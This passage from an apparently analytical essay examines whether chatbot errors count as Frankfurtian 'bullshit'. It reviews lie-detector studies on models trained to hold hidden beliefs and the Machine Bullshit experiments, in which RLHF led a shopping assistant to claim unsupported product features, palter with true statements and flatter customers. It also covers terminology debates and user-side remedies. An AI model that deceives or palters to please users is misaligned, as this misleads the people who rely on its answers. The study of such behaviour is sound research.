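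Levinstein and Herrmann borrow a stricter standard from Harding. A pattern inside a model represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it to do its task, and it can sometimes be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the pattern carries the information. To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers could alter it and see whether the model's answers change.

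Azaria and Mitchell accept that a model can have such information and still produce a false sentence. When they gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is one of the largest. "Smallest" is a likely word after "Pluto is the", because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest". The model can register that the whole sentence is false only after writing it.

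Their probe was also more accurate on the 20th of one model's 32 layers (71%) than on the last layer (64%), whose output the model uses to produce its next word. Some of the information was therefore harder to find in the last layer, though a different kind of probe might still have found it there.

A chatbot could represent the truth clearly and ignore it, like the orator who tells the cherry-tree story without believing it. Finding such a representation therefore wouldn't refute the charge by Hicks and colleagues that chatbots bullshit. They would be wrong only if the representation also influenced what the chatbot claimed.

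Researchers who build lie detectors for models face a similar problem, because they need cases where a model believes the opposite of what it claims. One solution is to infer the model's beliefs from its behavior in other circumstances. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a collection of conversations in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition is sensible but covers only lies that someone has asked for.

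In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. He tested four lie detectors on these models and on 31 publicly available models instructed to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying came from instructions, but the three that used internal numbers or word probabilities did much worse when it came from training.

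The fourth detector read the written reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, but partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. According to a summary of *Did you lie?*, most of the models that other researchers had trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they claimed.

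### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley, nevertheless attempts to measure indifference directly. Its measure of belief resembles Kadavath and colleagues'. The researchers ask the model whether a statement is true, and take the probability it gives to "yes" as the first word of its reply. Separately, they record whether the model claims to a user that the statement is true. Over many statements, they calculate

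Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The quantity r is the point-biserial correlation, an ordinary correlation in which one variable has only two values.

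For example, suppose the model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, μ₁ is 0.85 and μ₀ is 0.15. The standard deviation is about 0.354 and q is one half, so r is 0.70/0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99, and the index is 0.01. The table shows the results for other claims about the same four statements.

| Claims, in order of belief | r | Bullshit Index | Interpretation |
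|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| True, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 | Largely indifferent |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lying |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | None | None |

Liars and sincere speakers both score low on the index because, as Frankfurt held, both pay attention to what they believe. Only the sign of r distinguishes them. The index doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that sincerely reports mistaken beliefs also scores low, which separates honest mistakes from bullshit. But the index describes a set of claims, so we can't use it to determine whether a single answer, such as the pond story, is bullshit.

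The last row shows a more serious problem. If the model affirms every statement, there are no denied statements to average, so the index is undefined. Yet a model that affirms everything, whatever probability it assigns to each statement, is a very clear case of indifference to truth. A model that affirms nearly everything can also get a fairly low score. If it denies only the least likely of the four statements, its index is 0.35, even though it still affirms a statement to which it assigns an 80% probability of being false.

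### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* uses 1,200 imaginary shopping conversations. A customer sees the prices of three products, such as microwave ovens, and asks which have a certain feature. The assistant also sees a list of the products' features. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about that feature. They picked the cheapest product because a customer would be most pleased to hear that it has the feature.

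They compared Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| The assistant's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
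| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. In one conversation, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the three products had one, but the list didn't specify whether the third, which was the cheapest, did. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two products and added that the information on the third was unclear. Afterwards, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

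After RLHF, a yes from the model gave the customer little evidence that the product had the feature. It multiplied the odds by only about 1.4 (97.8/67.9), compared with about 7.4 (87.5/11.8) before RLHF. Yet satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of replies received the top rating.

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Because the model's measured beliefs deteriorated much less than its claims, the researchers conclude that RLHF made it less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Unlike the model in Wen and colleagues' faulty reading experiment, which lacked the information it needed to be right, the shopping assistant had the information and still learned to say yes.

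A model that says yes when it has no information about a feature resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, while one that says yes when it has information that the feature is absent looks more like a liar. The researchers report that RLHF increased false or unsupported claims more strongly where the feature was unspecified. The increase was larger there in percentage points (64 against 56), but the rate rose only fourfold, compared with nearly sixfold where the feature was absent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RLHF produces bullshit rather than lies.

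### Paltering and other ways to mislead

The researchers also looked for four kinds of misleading language, defined using work by Frankfurt and by Bergstrom and West. *Empty rhetoric* sounds persuasive but has no substance. *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a commitment, such as "many experts say". *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead. *Unverified claims* are confident assertions without support.

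One conversation about vacuum cleaners shows how paltering works. The customer needed a HEPA filter, which catches fine dust. Two of the three models had one, at $302 and $363. The third cost $268, and its filter type wasn't listed. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It also praised that model for being corded and bagless, but didn't mention that the filter type wasn't listed. Everything it said about the product may have been true, but a customer who didn't ask a follow-up question could easily buy the wrong one.

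The researchers used an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, to check the assistant's replies for the four forms. They also scored the customers' decisions and estimated how much this score changed when a reply contained each form. Negative numbers in the table mean worse decisions.

| Form | Increase after RLHF | Effect on decisions before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
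| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became more common, and the harm associated with it nearly doubled. This is plausible, because a customer who looks up a false claim may discover the error, but looking up a true one only confirms it. Paltering also makes deception harder for lie detectors to catch. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive without stating anything false, and questioned whether probes that look for false statements can detect this.

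However, the estimates don't prove that paltering caused the bad decisions. The statistical model behind them includes only the four forms, not whether the product had the feature. When the cheapest product lacks the feature, the assistant has more reason to palter, and buying that product is also a mistake. Some of the harm attributed to paltering may therefore come from this difference between conversations.

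The increases were much smaller outside the shopping conversations. On BullshitEval, a new set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products, each form rose by about 8–10% after RLHF. On questions about politics, the increases were 4–10%. In tests of larger models, asking a model to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, particularly in GPT-4o-mini. Prompts that set a company's interests against the user's increased all four forms, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

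Some of these assistants were doing what their instructions implied. One prompt cast the model as a salesperson selling a used red car with engine misfires and a history of minor accidents. GPT-4o-mini mentioned both problems, but called the car eye-catching and suggested the misfires might be easy to fix. A human salesperson who said this would probably be bullshitting, but whoever wrote the instructions would share the blame.

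The definition of weasel words is also too broad for a study of truthfulness. The judge's instructions list "some", "might" and "could" as typical signs. A model that isn't sure whether two medicines are safe together should use such words, because a novice needs that warning. The study found weasel words in 36–83% of replies about political opinions, depending on the model. Some were presumably evasive, but others may have been appropriately cautious.

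People agreed very little about what counted as each form. Ten people judged each of 30 replies for each form, with 1,200 participants in total. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

The AI judge matched the raters' majority verdict 70–90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. But those are the easy cases. Because the raters agreed so little overall, many of the other majorities must have been narrow. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their own verdicts, and 89–96% of those verdicts matched the judge's. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced people's verdicts.

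Agreement on paltering may have been low because participants saw only the conversation, not the background information that the assistant had. To recognise paltering, a reader has to know what the reply left out. Participants were in the same position as a novice, so they were unlikely to spot the omissions reliably.

### How much the index depends on the measure of belief

The shopping results are more convincing than the index because they don't depend on measuring the model's beliefs. The researchers knew what information they had given the assistant and could compare it with what the assistant claimed. The index measures belief using the probability of a first word, which the researchers accept may not fully capture the model's uncertainty. Their question about the product also allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the right answer was that the information was missing.

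RLHF can also change this number without changing what the model knows. Kadavath and colleagues found that it pushed their models' probabilities towards the extremes, and that dividing the underlying scores by 2.5 (adjusting the temperature) largely corrected this. The same distortion would turn beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.996, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.004. If the model still claimed true, false, true, false, its index would rise from 0.86 to 0.97, although its claims and its ranking of the four statements had not changed. For a sincere model, the distortion would slightly lower the index instead. We don't know how much of the reported rise of 0.285 comes from this distortion, but a comparison before and after RLHF should correct for it.

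The paper also reports an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, which would make both almost completely indifferent. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers used only scenarios in which the assistant had unfavourable information, such as a fund's high risks, and counted a claim as true if the assistant disclosed it. An ideal assistant would believe and disclose every such statement, so its index would be undefined. If a real model's beliefs are all close to 1, they vary too little to correlate strongly with what it discloses, and the index will be high even if the model is fairly honest.

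The correlations printed beside these scores don't match them either. The correlation given for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, would produce an index of 0.52. An index of 0.952 requires a correlation of −0.048 or 0.048, so the printed correlations are probably ten times too large. The researchers say that scores so close to the maximum may hide differences between prompts.

The comparison before and after RLHF used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current chatbots. The training rewarded customers' satisfaction right after the conversation, when those who had seen only the prices couldn't yet know whether the product had the feature. Companies also train their models for correctness and instruct them not to mislead users, so a commercial chatbot of 2026 may behave quite differently. The results are good evidence of what this kind of reward can do to a model, but they don't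 measure how often current chatbots ignore information they have.

### Measuring style instead

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2025), in *The BS-Meter*, measure the language of a text, so they don't need to know what a model believes. They took 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature* and had ChatGPT write an imitation of each from its title and the journal's instructions to authors. The imitations contained invented data and long vague passages. They then trained two programs to tell the real articles from the imitations, one by the words they used and the other by how the words appeared in context. Both did so perfectly. The BS-meter combines the programs' confidence levels into a score from 0 to 100, which is higher the more a text resembles ChatGPT's imitations.

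They applied it to texts that neither scientists nor ChatGPT had written. Manifestos of British political parties from 1945 to 2005 averaged 49.36, compared with 9.40 for transcripts of everyday speech. They also collected texts associated with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them consider pointless. These texts, such as corporate mission statements, averaged 52.47, and texts associated with more useful work averaged 28.87.

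These differences are large, but they don't show that the meter detects indifference to truth. It may partly be detecting polish, since manifestos, unlike conversations, are edited. The researchers also chose the job-related texts themselves, judging which jobs fit Graeber's description. Above all, the meter doesn't measure whether a claim is true or whether its author believed it. A sincere politician's accurate promise could score high, while a story invented in plain conversational English could score low. The meter is closer to the output-based accounts of Cova and Wyatt, though it doesn't assess whether a text is useful or accurate, as those accounts require.

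### Which kind of indifference the evidence supports

The shopping experiment comes close to Stokke and Fallis' test of whether a speaker would say the same thing even if she didn't believe it. The researchers changed whether the product had a feature and kept the rest of the conversation the same. After RLHF, the assistant said the product had it in 97.8% of conversations when this was true and in 67.9% when it was false. It must therefore have said so in both cases in at least 65.7% of conversations. Before RLHF, it did so in at most 11.8%. By this standard, RLHF made the assistant largely, though not completely, indifferent to the truth.

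This indifference concerns how a system's claims depend on the facts, so it doesn't require the system to have any attitude to the truth. A speaking clock stuck at noon has no attitudes, but it also makes the same announcement whatever the time. The assistant differs from the clock because its errors systematically favour what pleases the customer. *Machine Bullshit* calls this an "effective intent", meaning the outcome that the system prioritises in practice. If that is enough for an intention, the experiment also gives some support to the charge of hard bullshit. But it can't show that the assistant was trying to hide anything, because an assistant that had only learned that "yes" gets high ratings would produce the same results.

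The work on self-knowledge and probes suggests instead that models often have information about what is true or what they can answer, so a lack of information isn't always the reason they state falsehoods. It is still uncertain whether that information amounts to belief, and without belief a model can't be indifferent in the way that Frankfurt's orator is. Nobody measured ChatGPT's internal numbers for the pond story in October 2023, so we don't know whether it had some sign that the incident never happened and didn't use it, or had no information about it.

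## What changes if errors are called bullshit instead of hallucination

Errors like ChatGPT's pond story are usually called "hallucinations". Hicks and colleagues want to call them "bullshit" instead, partly for practical reasons. They argue that investors, policymakers and the public rarely know how a language model works, and so rely on metaphors when deciding what to do with one. A misleading metaphor could lead even people who know that chatbots make mistakes to make bad decisions.

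### The complaints about "hallucination"

A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there. Hicks and colleagues object that a language model doesn't perceive anything, so it can't misperceive. They think the word makes people picture a program trying to report what it has seen. In their view, this picture encourages hype among technology enthusiasts and could needlessly alarm the general public.

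They also object that the word "hallucination" makes an error sound like a malfunction. In the basic loop, a model predicts the next word in the same way whether the sentence turns out true or false. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why “Hallucination”?* similarly argues that the word allows for chatbots being wrong sometimes but still implies that they generally report reality accurately. Someone who can't check an answer might expect a malfunction to leave traces, such as a strange tone, but an ordinary false prediction leaves none. The objection fits current chatbots less well than the basic loop, because a chatbot may search the web for one question and answer another from memory, so its right and wrong answers sometimes come from different processes.

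Other complaints about the word "hallucination" concern blame. Hicks and colleagues repeat the journalist Benj Edwards's point that companies can blame a model for hallucinating instead of taking responsibility for its output. United Nations University likewise argues that the word lets developers avoid responsibility. Brookings extends the argument to any language that describes AI systems as if they were human, because responsibility seems vaguer if a system "decided" something than if a company configured and tested it.

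However, saying "the chatbot was bullshitting" also blames the chatbot, and in everyday use a bullshitter is a person. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, recommends the phrase "bullshit machine" and argues that it counteracts the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human features to programs (named after a 1960s chatbot). The word "machine" is probably the main reason the phrase would do this, and "hallucination machine" might work just as well.

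The word "bullshit" can also mislead, because many people use it for something false or worthless, whereas bullshit in Frankfurt's sense may be true. Someone who hears that ChatGPT is bullshit may conclude that it is usually wrong, which would be a serious misunderstanding of a 2026 model.

### Whether better inputs help

Hicks and colleagues say that people who think a chatbot is hallucinating will try to connect it to real sources, and that "attempts to do so have failed". That claim was too strong even in 2024. Research they cite found that ChatGPT answered simple mathematical questions moderately better when it could use Wolfram|Alpha, though it still often went wrong. Fast Company, reporting on their paper, wrote that access to databases of reliable information had reduced hallucinations in many contexts without eliminating them. The studies of web search that Kalai and colleagues cite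 also found fewer errors.

Errors have become rarer on tests of recall too, where models have no sources to consult, partly because some models now decline most of the questions they can't answer. Connecting models to sources can't explain this improvement, so Hicks and colleagues were right that engineers should also look for other ways to reduce errors.

But the word "hallucination" didn't stop engineers from doing so. Kalai and colleagues use it throughout their paper, yet they propose to fix the problem by changing how benchmarks score answers. They write that hallucinations "need not be mysterious". Specialists can use a technical term without taking the metaphor seriously. A politician or a patient who knows only the word could be easier to mislead.

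### Confabulation

Edwards prefers "confabulation", a term from psychology for filling a gap in memory convincingly without meaning to deceive. It describes the pond story fairly well and doesn't accuse anybody of bad faith. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) also compare the two words in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* and argue that precise metaphors can help researchers and the public understand these models.

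Hicks and colleagues reject "confabulation" for much the same reasons as "hallucination". The term comes from human psychology, and it implies that the model fills a gap only when it is wrong. They think the model does the same thing whether its output is right or wrong.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* narrows "hallucination" to a more useful term, "confabulation", which means a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if the model's answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers the program uses to pick its words. For example, when asked several times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

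The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were confabulations in this sense. A popular misconception is not a confabulation, because the model learned it from the training text and repeats it consistently. The paper also excludes systematic reasoning failures and cases where a model "lies" to get a reward, and calls it unhelpful to label all of these hallucinations.

The narrow definition helps people choose a remedy, because asking the question again can expose a confabulation but not a misconception. Hicks and colleagues apply "bullshit" to everything ChatGPT writes, including the true sentences, so the word doesn't help users decide which answers to check by asking again.

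### Botshit and careless speech

Some writers have coined words that draw attention to the people who use a model. Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer's "botshit", for example, is chatbot text that people use uncritically. By that definition, the six invented court cases became botshit only when the lawyers filed them. Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024) reports that some academics use the word more loosely, for bland AI-written passages in students' work.

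"Botshit" places much of the responsibility on the user. That is fair to the lawyers, who could have looked up the cases. It is less fair to a patient who follows wrong advice about two medicines, because she may have been as critical as she knew how to be.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell place the responsibility on companies instead. They call the output "careless speech" and propose a legal duty for providers to build truthful models. Carelessness is a practical standard because a court could find a company careless without deciding whether its program has a mind or whether anyone meant to deceive.

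Such a duty couldn't sensibly forbid every false answer, since no developer can yet prevent them all without making the model useless. But a company can measure how often its model is wrong, which the patient can't do. A court might reasonably ask why a company released a model that answers almost everything if it could have released one that declines doubtful questions.

### The dispute over AI in universities

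Much of the argument over the word has been about universities, where students use chatbots on subjects they are only beginning to learn. Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the term "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, use the word "bullshit" in an argument against replacing human teachers with AI. They argue that telling someone something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Students can ask a teacher to defend a formula she gives them, and blame her if she was careless. Because a program can't be responsible for anything, they conclude that it can't tell anyone anything.

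Sparrow and Flenady go further and call AI output strictly meaningless. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a child announces that the house is on fire and then starts playing with a teddy bear. We would say she doesn't understand the word "fire", because someone who did would be inclined to run. They think a program can't mean what it appears to say, because it can't act at all.

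But they accept that AI output can be evidence. If a program has reported rain only when it was raining, its report is a good reason to expect rain, just as other people's wet umbrellas are. This is a large concession, because a student who wants the date of a battle may not care whether she has testimony or evidence, as long as it is reliable.

Sparrow and Flenady answer that facts are only part of an education. Students also have to learn skills, which takes practice and feedback from someone who already has them, and a good teacher shows them why anyone would care about the subject. These are serious reasons to keep human teachers, but most of them would also apply to a program that never made a mistake, so they don't depend on whether its output is bullshit.

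*Cut the bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025) criticises proposals to let students work with AI as long as they take responsibility for its accuracy. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse because it makes students answer for claims they can't yet assess. They think "hallucination" disguises the problem by suggesting that the program wants to report on the world and occasionally breaks down. They also fear that students who learn mainly from AI will never acquire the skills to check it. The worry about checking is realistic, since the learners in Li and colleagues' experiment did not report most of their chatbot's errors.

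*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a published rebuttal by Daniel Plate and James Hutson, objects that people have for centuries learned from tools that aren't agents. Sparrow and Flenady can answer this for books, at least, because a book has an author who chose its words and vouches for them, whereas the designers of a chatbot may never see what it writes.

In their rebuttal, Plate and Hutson also argue that the teaching relationships Flenady and Sparrow describe don't exist in today's huge, impersonal universities. Flenady and Sparrow describe much the same conditions, with large classes and overworked staff on insecure contracts, but conclude that universities should pay for smaller classes. Plate and Hutson think demand is too high and resources too scarce to rely on human teaching alone. This part of the dispute is about money, so using a different word for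 errors wouldn't settle it.

Plate and Hutson add that calling students' responsibility "perverse" undermines their agency and critical thinking. This concern is reasonable for students who know enough to check an answer, but critical thinking alone won't tell a beginner that a statistical formula is wrong. Their point about access is stronger, because some people have no teacher. Sparrow and Flenady themselves call it a difficult, open question whether to offer disadvantaged students an inferior education when the alternative is none.

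Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, thinks the word "bullshit" hinders good teaching. In his view, it encourages "prohibitionists", who want to ban AI from assessments and catch offenders, and "diversionists", who set tasks that AI can't yet do well or return to supervised exams. He expects bans to fail. In a 2025 survey he cites, 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% the year before. In another study, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written coursework, and 94% of it went undetected.

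Routledge would rather teach students how the technology works and how to question its output. In his journal article, he argues that talk of bullshit undermines harm reduction, which means making a risky practice safer when people are unlikely to give it up.

The survey suggests that Hicks was too hopeful about putting students off using AI. "ChatGPT is bullshit" was read more than 400,000 times within a month of its publication in June 2024, but students' use of AI still rose steeply. It might have risen even more without the paper, so the figures don't show that the word had no effect.

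They can't show that the word "bullshit" does harm either. Flenady and Sparrow call AI output bullshit, but they consider a total ban neither possible nor desirable. A lesson of the kind Routledge wants could even begin with the idea behind the word, that a model can produce a confident answer without a good basis for it.

Routledge suggests replacing the general charge of bullshit with narrower terms. He calls a confident but baseless explanation "botsplaining", and flattering replies that threaten critical thinking "botlicking". Students can learn to notice flattery in any subject, but botsplaining is harder for a beginner to recognise. She would need to know something about liver enzymes, for example, to see that an explanation involving them was baseless.

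### Whether labels change what people do

Both sides assume that the choice of word affects how people picture a chatbot, and therefore how much they trust it or how carefully they check its answers. No published experiment seems to have tested this, for example by showing two groups the same answers, calling the errors "hallucinations" for one group and "bullshit" for the other, and comparing what the groups do.

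Experiments on other kinds of wording and presentation only partly support the assumption. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested short videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. People who watched the companion video credited the models with more developed cognitive and emotional capacities than other participants did. So presentation can affect what people believe about a model's mind, although a video is a much stronger influence than a single word. The tool and machine videos changed people's attitudes to language models but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities, which suggests that the phrase "bullshit machine" may not correct such beliefs either.

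In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 954 participants to read descriptions of fictitious AI systems in either human-like or more mechanical language. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like language. Trust seemed to depend more on the type of product combined with the kind of human-like language. "Hallucination" could therefore give people a wrong idea of how a model works without making them trust it more. But participants only rated their trust in fictitious products, so we don't know whether the wording would have affected how they checked a real answer.

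A direct test of the word "bullshit" would have to count both the wrong answers and the right answers that people accept, because the word might only make them more suspicious of everything. Hicks and colleagues' advice to be wary of relying on any of ChatGPT's outputs could easily have this effect. To be more useful than that, the word would have to make people look up claims they would otherwise accept, and they would need to know enough to understand what they found.

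## What helps users who cannot check

Using a different word for errors would not help a patient tell whether a chatbot's advice about her medicines is right. Some remedies require almost no effort from her, because the developer changes how the model words its answers or trains it to decline questions when its answer would be doubtful. Links and visible contradictions give her something to check, but checking takes time and attention. Warnings and lessons are meant to change how she reads. Any of these remedies can also make people reject right answers, so a remedy is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

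### Wording that admits doubt

The wording of an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on full answers to medical questions. Its 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, recorded in July 2023, four right and four wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

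People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, while those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% right. People who saw general hedges got 67.9% right, not a significant improvement over no hedges. People without AI got 74.2% right, probably because 93% of them searched the web, compared with only 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

The table shows what happened within the two groups that saw hedges. "Accepted" means that the participant's final answer matched the AI's.

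| Group | Answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First person | With a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| General | Without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| General | With a hedge | 52% | 17% |

A first-person hedge stopped people accepting about 8 in every 100 wrong answers and made them reject about 3 in every 100 right ones. This improved their accuracy overall in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, the same hedges would lower people's accuracy. For general hedges, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates have wide margins of error. By the same reasoning, if the AI had been right more than about three quarters of the time, people given unhedged answers would have outscored people without AI.

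However, the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges could help only by making people more careful. In the first-person group, for example, people searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Hedges are much more useful if the model hedges a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and hedges 80 of its 100 wrong answers and 90 of its right ones (invented figures). Then 47% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the others. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can avoid 80 errors by rejecting every hedged answer, but will also reject 90 right answers.

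If the model hedges all 1,000 answers, 10% of the hedged answers are wrong, the same as the overall error rate. The hedges don't help the reader tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, so the reader can only reject every answer or ignore the hedges. This is why the wording has to match the model's real confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues' results also suggest.

Readers also have to understand what the model's confidence means. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most of the screenshots indicated high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The averages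 for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A meaningless confidence label therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small and nobody had to act on the answer.

In interviews, some people took a confidence of 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Warren and colleagues also found that people lost more trust when a confident answer was wrong, and they suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution. But if developers take this advice too far, their chatbots will hedge every answer.

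More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying uncertainty. People who saw it marked on individual tokens agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their final answers than people who saw it marked on the relations in the text.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that declines when it is unsure protects people who would have accepted its guess, without requiring any judgment from them. It also withholds some right answers, but in Kalai and colleagues' test, the errors GPT-5 avoided far outnumbered the right answers it withheld. Scoring that rewards abstention would encourage developers to build such models. Fisher proposes that a chatbot verify its answers before showing them, which would also require no judgment from users.

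When a model declines to answer a question, the user may look it up or ask someone, but she may also try another chatbot that is more willing to guess. Refusals may also make less confident users wary of the answers the model does give, as Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment suggested. If a model mainly declines questions it would have got wrong, its remaining answers deserve more trust, but users would have to know that it works this way.

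### Links to sources

A link lets the reader compare an answer with something other than the model's own text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from Theta, a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, or both.

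The last column of the table gives the ratio F/H from earlier, which is lower when people are better at filtering out errors.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | F/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% | 1.16 |
| An explanation | 83% | 22% | 1.06 |
| Links | 68% | 27% | 0.93 |
| An explanation and links | 77% | 20% | 0.96 |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links without an explanation led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in accepted wrong answers. Even the best ratio in the table is close to 1, so people's judgment did little to filter out Theta's errors.

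One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they rejected 37% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. They also accepted more of the right answers (82% compared with 75%) and took about twice as long. People chose whether to open the links, so some of this difference may be because those who opened them were more careful or doubtful to begin with.

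More worryingly, people who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. Some readers presumably missed the passage they needed or didn't see that it contradicted Theta. The questions were mostly general knowledge, so a novice reading a specialist source would probably do worse. Others may barely have read the pages. In Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment on hedges, one participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

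Links can also make an answer more convincing to people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated how much they trusted the replies. They trusted replies with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. They trusted replies with random citations less than those with relevant ones, so some people evidently noticed the difference. But participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 replies, or about 10%.

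In this experiment, Ding and colleagues let ChatGPT write each reply first and then searched the web for related pages, so even the relevant citations were not the source of the answers. A reader seeing the numbered citations would naturally have assumed that the reply came from those pages. Many current chatbots search before they write, which makes their links more likely to support the text, but the reader can't see which order a chatbot followed.

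Checking a link helps only if the linked page is a fair test of the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and others in which popular AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI answers, often involving the sources. Users cannot learn from either result how often a page cited by a current chatbot fails to support the sentence beside it.

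An invented page is the easiest citation error to catch, because the link doesn't work. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that didn't exist. It is harder to notice that a real page describes a different drug, or presents as a possibility what the chatbot stated as fact. The interviewees wanted the chatbot to show the exact passage it had used, which would save them from searching a long page. However, quotations can also mislead, as they did in Si and colleagues' study.

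### Contradictions

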